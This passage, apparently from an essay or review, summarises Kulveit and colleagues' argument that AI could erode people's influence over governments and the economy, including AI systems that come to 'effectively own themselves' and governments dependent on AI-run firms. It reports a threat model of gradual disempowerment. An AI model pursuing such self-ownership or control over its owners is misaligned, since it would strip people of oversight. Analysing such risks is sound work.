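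Their answer to accumulation also relies on voters keeping control of taxes and regulation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken people's influence over governments as well as over the economy. They also describe AI systems that might come to "effectively own themselves", regardless of who legally owns them. If governments came to depend on AI-run firms for most of their revenue, they would have less reason to side with a human shareholder in a dispute with one of those firms.
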